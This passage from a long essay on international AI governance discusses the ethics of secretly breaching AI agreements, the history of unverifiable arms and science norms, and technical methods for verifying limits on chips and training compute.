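Kant considered a close version of this argument. A ruler might claim that he made a promise as sovereign but has a duty, as the state's highest official, to break it when the state's survival is at stake. Under Kant's publicity test, this policy is unjust because announcing it would defeat it. Other states would avoid alliances with the ruler or unite against him.

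A duty to one group also does not usually permit wronging another, just as a lawyer may not forge evidence for a client. And a government's own citizens are among the people whom a secret training run would endanger, and they have not consented to it either. These replies work well against a government that merely wants an advantage. They are less convincing if the danger to the country is real and immediate, since few people believe that a state must keep a promise even if doing so would destroy it.

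In most cases, a government's duty to its citizens would justify leaving an agreement openly rather than cheating on it. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice when its vital interests are in danger, which warns the other parties and gives them time to protect themselves. A government could claim that only a secret breach would save its people, but it would then have to explain why open withdrawal would not. It might argue that a warning would provoke an attack or a faster race, but officials who had already decided to cheat could use the same argument as a pretext.

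### Trust in people who keep to rules

Some psychological evidence suggests that a reputation for keeping to duties is useful in itself. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, 2016) used dilemmas such as whether to push one man off a footbridge, into the path of a runaway trolley, to save five others. Across five studies, participants generally saw people who refused to sacrifice one person for several as more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as partners. They also entrusted them with more money in economic games.

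States may not judge one another the way the participants judged strangers. If they did, a government that would not break its promises to get better results might find it easier to get others to sign. But the participants knew little about the strangers except their answer to a dilemma. Intelligence agencies have records of past conduct, satellite images and estimates of what a rival would gain by cheating, and they know that a hostile government can profess any principle it likes. A government may also lose power before it has to keep its promise. And refusing to push a man off a bridge means refusing to harm someone, which is different from keeping an arms agreement with a rival.

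*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), a later experiment by Everett and a large international team, presented dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic to nearly 24,000 members of the public in 22 countries. Participants placed less trust in leaders who would sacrifice some people to save more. But they placed more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, for example by sending medical supplies wherever they would do the most good instead of keeping them for their own country. Leaders may therefore be able to consider foreigners' lives without losing the public's trust. However, the experiment did not test whether one government would trust another to keep an agreement it could not fully verify.

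## What happened to norms that could not be verified

States have banned weapons, and scientists have banned experiments, without being able to check whether others complied. These bans give some evidence on whether moral condemnation restrains people when monitoring is weak. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) argue in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* that a norm must be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable to have a tangible effect on what states do. The treaty against biological weapons was adoptable but neither verifiable nor enforceable.

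### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can grow the same bacteria in the same tanks. The treaty did not set up an inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one today.

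The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian drug industry. Some who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty gave Washington no way to prove otherwise.

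In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible for years. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it could not force an inspection. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that Moscow had continued the weapons work in breach of the treaty. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day that April.

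The Soviet programme ran for almost twenty years and was exposed only through an accident, a defector and the collapse of the government. Nobody penalised Moscow under the treaty. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to suspect sites, but the visits ended in disputes within a few years, and some Russian military laboratories never opened to outsiders.

As far as anyone knows, most other parties complied. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls it an underlying success that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty may deserve less credit than that, because biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them, so many governments had little reason to want them.

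In the 1990s governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and site visits. The talks ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits would expose defensive research and company secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

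The member states put verification back on the agenda in 2022 and set up a working group. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. CBW Events explains that this figure overstates progress, because agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the whole text fails, and any delegation can block it. The passages on verification mostly set out what a further group would discuss. The United States questioned the words "legally binding", and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The working group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December, ahead of a review conference in 2027. If that conference only starts new processes, some measures may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

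Russia now presents itself as a supporter of verification. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to the news agency Interfax. He also accused unnamed states of conducting military biological activity abroad under peaceful pretexts. Without inspectors, other governments have no agreed way to settle such an accusation.

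### Edited embryos

Scientists had a norm against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the child cannot consent, the changes pass to later generations, and the editing tools can alter genes by mistake. An international summit in Washington declared in 2015 that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also barred the practice but carried no criminal penalty. Nobody routinely checked fertility clinics for violations, and a baby's appearance would not reveal that its genes had been edited.

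In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected in private, but none had stopped him. The story came out when a journalist found documents in a public register of clinical trials, and He then confirmed it in online videos.

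Scientists around the world, including more than a hundred in China, condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos.

The norm did not stop He Jiankui, but it helped to ensure that he faced severe consequences for breaching it. The case offers only limited reassurance about AI, for two reasons. First, he published what he had done because he wanted recognition and expected at least some praise. A clinic that edited embryos for paying clients, or a state that trained a forbidden model, would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Second, unlike a state, he was subject to a government that could imprison him.

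The norm may also face more commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing, though it promised to study safety before attempting any births.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Everyone would notice a breach, so compliance with this norm is easy to verify. The case is still useful because governments have sometimes refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate in kind.

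The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains this restraint in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) by comparing American decisions in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain well why the United States did not use them there. Tannenwald argues that officials increasingly saw nuclear use as illegitimate. Some were themselves revolted by the idea, while others only feared how the public and allies would react. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is the belief that nuclear weapons are different from conventional ones.

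American opinion about Hiroshima seemed to support her. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings (Stanford News, 2017). *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that by 2015 only 28.5% endorsed the decision to drop both bombs, while 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration and 14.4% opposed any use. But respondents did not have to choose between a nuclear strike and another outcome they wanted to avoid.

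In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear US strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that, in a fictional news story, was building a nuclear bomb. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the chance for the conventional strike varied between groups. When the conventional strike also had a 90% chance, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance, and to about 51% when it had a 45% chance.

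A strict taboo should not weaken this quickly as nuclear weapons become more useful militarily. Press, Sagan and Valentino conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it largely by its consequences. Many opponents of nuclear use worried that an American strike would set a precedent for other countries, which is a consequentialist reason to keep a rule.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice that Truman's government believed it faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can order an invasion likely to kill another 20,000, or try to end the war by bombing a major city. One group read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill 2 million. About 60% of each group approved of the strike, according to an abstract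 of the paper.

People may approve of a presidential order that they would not have chosen themselves. Preble notes that when participants were asked for their own choice, they favoured the strike that would kill 100,000 over the invasion, but not the one that would kill 2 million. A further version added a peace deal that would let Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. In that version, 41.1% favoured the deal and 40.3% still favoured the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000.

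These answers fit neither a taboo against nuclear use nor an impartial weighing of consequences. Between the two nuclear scenarios, the number of Iranian deaths for each American soldier saved rose from five to 100, yet approval stayed the same. Some participants openly expressed hatred of Iranians when explaining their choice. A leader who counted on the public to punish a breach of the norm could be badly mistaken.

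Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the experiments' fictional scenarios leave out real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, calls this evidence impressive but contested and finds its theory problematic. Participants also had no responsibility for the decision and no allies or generals to answer to. The surveys are therefore better evidence against a deep taboo among the American public than against restraint among leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons for eighty years.

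Later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested how people would react if another country used a nuclear weapon. Support for the strike ranged from 37 to 54% and was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, which may have made a strike seem safer. Still, a norm that depends on outsiders' condemnation is weaker if outsiders excuse attacks by their allies and partners.

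### Nuclear tests: strong monitoring without a treaty in force

Nuclear testing is almost the reverse of the biological case, because tests can be detected but the treaty banning them was still not in force in 2026. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

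States have nevertheless behaved much as if the nuclear test ban applied. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. Good monitoring probably helped, since nobody could expect to hide a large test.

Small tests are harder to detect. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US arms control official, accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and of using methods that muffle the tremors. China denied it. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test then, but its stations are designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. An inspection of the site might have helped, but states can demand one only once the treaty is in force. The accusation came a few months after Donald Trump said the United States would resume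 testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. An unresolved suspicion can therefore put pressure on a norm even when monitoring is good.

### Duty and self-interest point the same way

In every case, parties had selfish reasons to do what morality also required, so these norms may not have caused the restraint that followed them.

| Norm | Moral objection to a breach | Selfish reason to comply |
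|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons | Disease spreads to civilians | The weapons are unreliable, and poorer enemies could copy them cheaply |
| No births from edited embryos | The child bears a risk without consent | A scientist could lose funding, a career or liberty |
| No nuclear use | A strike kills civilians on a huge scale | Enemies may retaliate or follow the precedent |
| No nuclear tests | Tests feed an arms race and can spread fallout | States that have tested a lot keep their lead if everyone stops |

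The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, while China carried out 45. A worldwide halt required little sacrifice from the United States and preserved its advantage.

Moral condemnation can also create selfish reasons for restraint. A president who rejects a nuclear strike only because allies would be appalled is acting from self-interest, but the allies would be appalled because they think the strike is wrong. Without the moral norm, the president would not have this selfish reason to hold back.

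The clearest evidence that states comply out of duty would be a state that could gain a great deal from cheating, was sure that nobody would find out, and complied anyway. Outsiders could hardly ever identify such a state, because they could not tell whether it had complied, though historians might find the evidence in an archive decades later. Breaches are easier to document. The Soviet programme and He's experiment show that condemnation does not stop some determined violators, but nobody can count the governments and scientists it discouraged.

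Landmines are a similarly ambiguous case. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States never ratified the 1997 treaty banning them but gradually stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile. The stigma may have influenced these decisions, or US forces may have needed mines less. More recently, several European countries near Russia have left the treaty, mainly because they fear an attack.

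### How AI differs

Biological weapons have no lawful customers and nuclear explosions earn nobody a profit, but a more capable AI model can bring its developer large revenues. The same model may help a hospital, an army and a criminal. Companies and their investors would therefore press for exceptions to a limit on AI from the start. Moral disgust is also likely to be weaker than it is for biological weapons, because a forbidden training run looks like any other work in a data centre.

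AI development also leaves less time to expose a violation. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission. In Gan's main example, a country that had paused its AI work would have at most twelve months to respond to a secret breakout. After that, other countries might still be able to punish the violator through condemnation, but this would not restore the balance.

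AI has fewer actors to monitor than embryo editing does, at least for now. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable models, while many fertility clinics could in principle try what He Jiankui did. Monitors enforcing a cap on very large training runs would have a short list of suspects, though the list would grow as better methods reduced the compute needed. A ban on a research technique would cover far more people from the start.

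### Declarations without enforcement

Governments have so far relied mostly on declarations about AI. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced their own texts. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that more declarations may do harm. He compares issuing them to printing money, because each one influences behavior less when declarations multiply and the capacity to enforce them does not.

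Floridi thinks the warnings about AI are true, but that companies and officials have learned to expect no action to follow. Signing a statement has almost no downside for governments and companies, while refusing can hurt their reputations, so they sign and carry on as before. Sweijs and Romansky describe similar behaviour as "norm signalling". The public may also believe that somebody is in control, which weakens the demand for binding rules. Meanwhile, campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles.

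The usual reply is that soft rules, meaning rules without legal force, can become law. Decades of non-binding principles on data protection preceded the EU's binding regulation, and voluntary AI principles influenced the EU's AI Act. Floridi accepts this but distinguishes soft rules that prepare for law from those that only replace it. He lists four signs that a soft rule is preparing for law: an expiry date or review, a timetable for a binding text, duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He finds none of them in the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations. The OECD's AI principles meet the test better because member states review one another's progress. By the same test, the unpublished Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks like a substitute for law.

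Floridi doubts that the whole world could follow the European route. The EU had a powerful regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject. Nuclear rules did become established internationally, but the IAEA did not exist until 1957, nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, while AI capabilities change within months or years.

His evidence that each declaration weakens the next is limited. It comes largely from research on people who ignore repeated alarms and from the failure of self-regulation in the digital industry. He concedes that he would be wrong if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. Embryo editing is a partial counterexample, since criminal law followed a scientists' declaration, though only after a scandal and within one country. The biological weapons treaty also complicates his argument, because it was legally binding from the start but had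 no credible means of enforcement.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human intervention, show how the two kinds of soft rule can compete. In 2026, experts from the 128 states in a UN weapons convention agreed on a definition and some basic principles, according to *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026). At least 50 countries then wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States instead proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, WGCU reports, and Russia and Israel were also expected to oppose binding rules.

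The convention works by consensus. Its members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 but could not agree to ban landmines. Supporters of a landmine ban then negotiated their treaty outside the UN process, without the countries that objected. That approach would work much less well for limits on AI development, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. Floridi sees more hope in narrow agreements on catastrophic risks, which even rivals have a common interest in preventing.

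## Verifying chips and training runs

The consequentialist case for an AI norm depends on whether the norm makes a catastrophe less likely. A government that accepts a norm on those grounds needs to know whether another party is making a dangerous advance, and whether it would learn of one in time to respond. A small breach that doesn't affect the risk of catastrophe matters much less. People who design verification systems seldom name a moral theory, so the link between this argument and their methods is an inference from what the argument requires.

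Monitors cannot measure danger, so most proposals have them measure compute instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous systems until an international body approved a safety case, a developer's argument and evidence that a system is safe. The paper uses limits on training compute as a substitute because the science of AI safety is still too immature for that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that monitors could prove that a training run stayed below a cap without showing that the cap prevents any harm.

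A lower cap gives the other parties more time to respond. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that existing models help researchers build better ones, so a violator that starts from a higher level reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. But a violator needs fewer chips to exceed a lower cap, which makes the violation harder to find.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

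The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty that shows what monitors might have to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would limit training as follows:

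| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Runs that need approval could use only techniques on an agreed list, and the coalition's technical staff could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

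The draft also limits how much computing power anyone may hold without supervision. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

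These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposals with a fixed cap, and the caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The difference has a large effect on how many hidden chips would matter. At the speed that MIRI assumes, the times are roughly these:

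| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Monitors could overlook a thousand hidden chips without much risk of a violation under the higher cap, though they would have less than two weeks to find them under MIRI's. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is probably not dangerous with today's methods. MIRI set its cap low to leave a margin in case methods improve, so a government that cared only about consequences might treat a run slightly above the cap as a warning and not yet as an emergency.

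### What each method can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation they need. National technical means need little or no cooperation, inspections need the suspected state's permission, and other methods need special rules for advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The last column of the table below draws mainly on those ratings.

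| Method | What it measures | What it cannot see | What it reveals to the inspector | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips exist, who owns them and where they are | What the chips are doing | The size and location of a country's AI capacity | Partly |
| National technical means | Large buildings, heat and power use | Small sites and the work inside large ones | Only what an outsider can observe | Yes, for large sites |
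| On-site inspection | Equipment at a known site | Calculations inside a chip, and unknown sites | The site's layout and security, perhaps other secrets | Yes |
| Telling training from inference | Patterns in power use and data traffic | The purpose of the work | Roughly what kind of work customers do | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
| Re-running samples | Whether work matches its records | Work that nobody recorded | Little, if a trusted computer makes the comparison | Not against a determined state |
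| Cryptographic proof | Whether a stated calculation gave a stated result | Computers outside the system | Almost nothing except the result | Only for small jobs |
| Hardware that limits use | How much a chip has done, or whether it has permission to run | Chips without the feature | Little, but whoever holds the keys gains power over the chips | No |

### Counting chips

A count of new chips can begin at the factory because a few companies control the essential steps. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each AI chip from manufacture to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation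 Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA that could serve as a model.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Monitors who know a chip's owner may still not know where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further research. If these were all H100s and one party controlled them, it could use them to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. The chips more likely belong to many owners who use them for ordinary purposes, but monitors would need a fuller census to confirm this.

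Software could help by checking where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari thinks this will be feasible soon and cites an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. This method does not show what the chip is computing.

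Chip counting also depends on manufacturing staying concentrated. China is building its own supply chain, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari therefore thinks governments have limited time to introduce controls through a handful of suppliers.

### Watching from outside

Satellites can find a large data centre without the host country's consent, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This is one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

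Monitors looking for smaller sites also have far more buildings to consider. Estimates suggest that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many ordinary businesses use that much power too. Electricity records can help monitors narrow the search if utilities share them, but monitors cannot use them to tell AI training from, say, weather simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

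These figures describe sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its data centres, monitors cannot rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach even the 10²⁷ cap in about four months. Satellites alone therefore cannot verify that a determined state is complying with either cap, but they are still useful as a first step in helping inspectors decide where to ask for access.

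### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors at a declared site can count chips, check serial numbers, trace cables, seal equipment and leave tamper-proof cameras behind. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

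Periodic inspections could miss a violation that takes only days. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors permanent access at first and require declared sites to be within 12 hours of an international airport. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. Sites that matter to national security could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners, which would protect secrets but reduce what the other side could observe directly.

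Even a permanent inspector cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. If no other method gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, which inspectors can verify. This is the most dependable check available today, but it prevents any permitted use of the chips. Most other methods are meant to let useful work continue.

### Telling training from inference

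An agreement could limit new training without shutting down existing AI services if monitors could tell training from inference. The two tend to leave different patterns in power use, network traffic, and processor and memory activity. Software that looks for these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to Ansari. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it.

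As in the earlier monitoring example, most alarms would be false if violations were rare. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, software that classified 95% of each kind of job correctly would flag, on average, nine or ten forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs. Only about 16% of its alarms would be correct, so inspectors would need another way to examine the flagged jobs.

Governments could also try to make training impractical rather than recognise it. MIRI's draft, for instance, would allow limits on how fast chips exchange data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes measures such as wiping the machines' memory every few minutes and recomputing their outputs to check that they carry almost no hidden information. The post offers one person's guess that developers would need at least a year to adapt their training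 methods, if they could do so at all. Governments could use that year to build better checks. The estimate would not hold if AI greatly accelerated the developers' work, which is the kind of situation a pause is supposed to prevent.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Laws in the European Union, the United States and China rely partly on what companies report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Inspectors could check a report by repeating some of the work it describes.

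*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains how this could work for a data centre. Devices on the network cables record the data that machines exchange. With each record, the system stores a code that would expose any later change, as in Harack and colleagues' design. Inspectors choose some records at random, and computers in a room with no outside connection repeat the calculations and compare the results. The inspectors do not need to see the data.

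Random sampling makes this affordable. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding a false one, even if there are a hundred million records. If only 0.1% are false, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that repeating a calculation always exposes a false record. In practice, the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time, so engineers have to distinguish those differences from deception.

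Records with no errors in them could still leave out some of the work. Monitors can estimate from power use how much computing a site has done, then check whether the declared work adds up to the same total. But if their estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s could be wrong by 2%, the work of 200 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, though they would need 160 years to reach 10²⁷.

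Baker and colleagues say these methods still have unsolved technical problems. Engineers need better estimates of how much power a given job should use, tests for data designed to fool a re-run, and small computing centres that both sides trust.

### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography may allow a state to prove that it kept to a limit without handing over its secrets. Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is valid without seeing the data.

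In one version, used for training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during the run and records the data used in between. A verifier can replay the work between two copies and check whether it gets the same result. Another version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This would protect secrets best, but it takes too much computation for large training runs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends re-running samples for now and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a later option.

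Some chips can also produce a signed statement about the program they ran. Nvidia designed this feature on the H100 to protect customers who share a cloud service. Ansari reports that it did not yet work across many chips at once, although Nvidia planned to extend it. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, so the feature is better suited to small, specific checks, such as confirming that a safety test gave the declared result.

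### Hardware that limits use

A chip could count its own operations and stop at a limit, or work only while it had a valid digital licence. Such controls would prevent some violations instead of just detecting them. This could help when there is little time to respond, because governments would not first have to agree on what to do.

The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers built them for fixing faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an adversary. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop more secure versions, and it would take about another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years, provided monitors already knew where the chips were.

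A state that owns the chips can examine and alter them in its own laboratories. Ansari argues that complete protection is unrealistic and that the aim should be to ensure that any tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Altering thousands of chips one at a time would be very expensive. A more serious danger is that someone builds a hidden weakness into a whole production run, which gives China and the United States reason to distrust each other's chips.

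Remote off-switches also raise a political objection, because countries that import chips would depend on whoever could disable them. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each use. That would make abuse less likely, but one of those governments might be the suspected violator. A consequentialist would have to weigh the danger of abuse against the benefits of the switch.

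### How the designs combine these methods

Two designs published in July 2025 combine many of the same tools but make different assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work too. Their system, which includes a neutral data centre, therefore strongly emphasises confidentiality. They judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons, unlike rules on data centres, would still be hard to verify after five years of serious effort.

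Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. States could start using these three with little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Until engineers have done much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

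The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had only a 40% chance of revealing a violation and they failed independently, all six together would reveal it about 95% of the time, and the three human layers alone 78% of the time. The 40% figure is invented, and the real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that can intimidate its engineers could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

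The two taxonomies of 2026 place the main weakness in different parts of the system. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for a treaty is also the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, because inspectors can always have the power cut. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as dangerous models need less compute. Both could be right. A state that accepted widespread shutdowns could do without much of the hardware that Ansari finds immature, but it would still have to find the hidden chips. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare devote more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

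On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify each other's safety commitments. It describes three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, an inspector's visit would be oversight, a cryptographic record proof, and a control built into a chip infrastructure. Shih and colleagues also call for research that both countries can trust. That trust would matter most for proof and infrastructure, since a government can train its own inspectors but may have to rely on someone else's code or chips.

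Engineers also need to know what governments want to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples, such as whether a company is running the same model that passed a safety test. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in demand for them. It says some tools can check many kinds of claim and others only one. On the consequentialist argument, priority should go to tools that would reveal a large hidden advance early.

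### Plan A and the "hardwired pause"

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, includes a five-year verified pause. Ansari estimates that secure metering on chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely. A pause that began soon would therefore have to rely at first on chip counts, inspectors and switched-off chips.

Verification would also have to improve during the pause. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, so a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10²⁴ at the end. A thousand hidden H100s would have needed 32 years to train a model with that capability at the start, but would need only about seven weeks at the end. A halt to research on training methods would slow this trend, if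 the parties could verify the halt. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks even without better methods, because the number of chips keeps growing.

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described another kind of pause in Mint in October 2026. Under the "hardwired pause" that they and other researchers propose, factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models but could still make chips for inference, including chips with one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. Scientists could keep using training chips for declared work at internationally supervised sites.

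This would make declared chips much easier to verify, because monitors would check the factory's designs instead of working out what each chip was doing. The professors believe the pause could last a decade or more, because going well beyond a model such as OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They also think a built-in model would make better commercial sense during a pause, since it would not go out of date so quickly.

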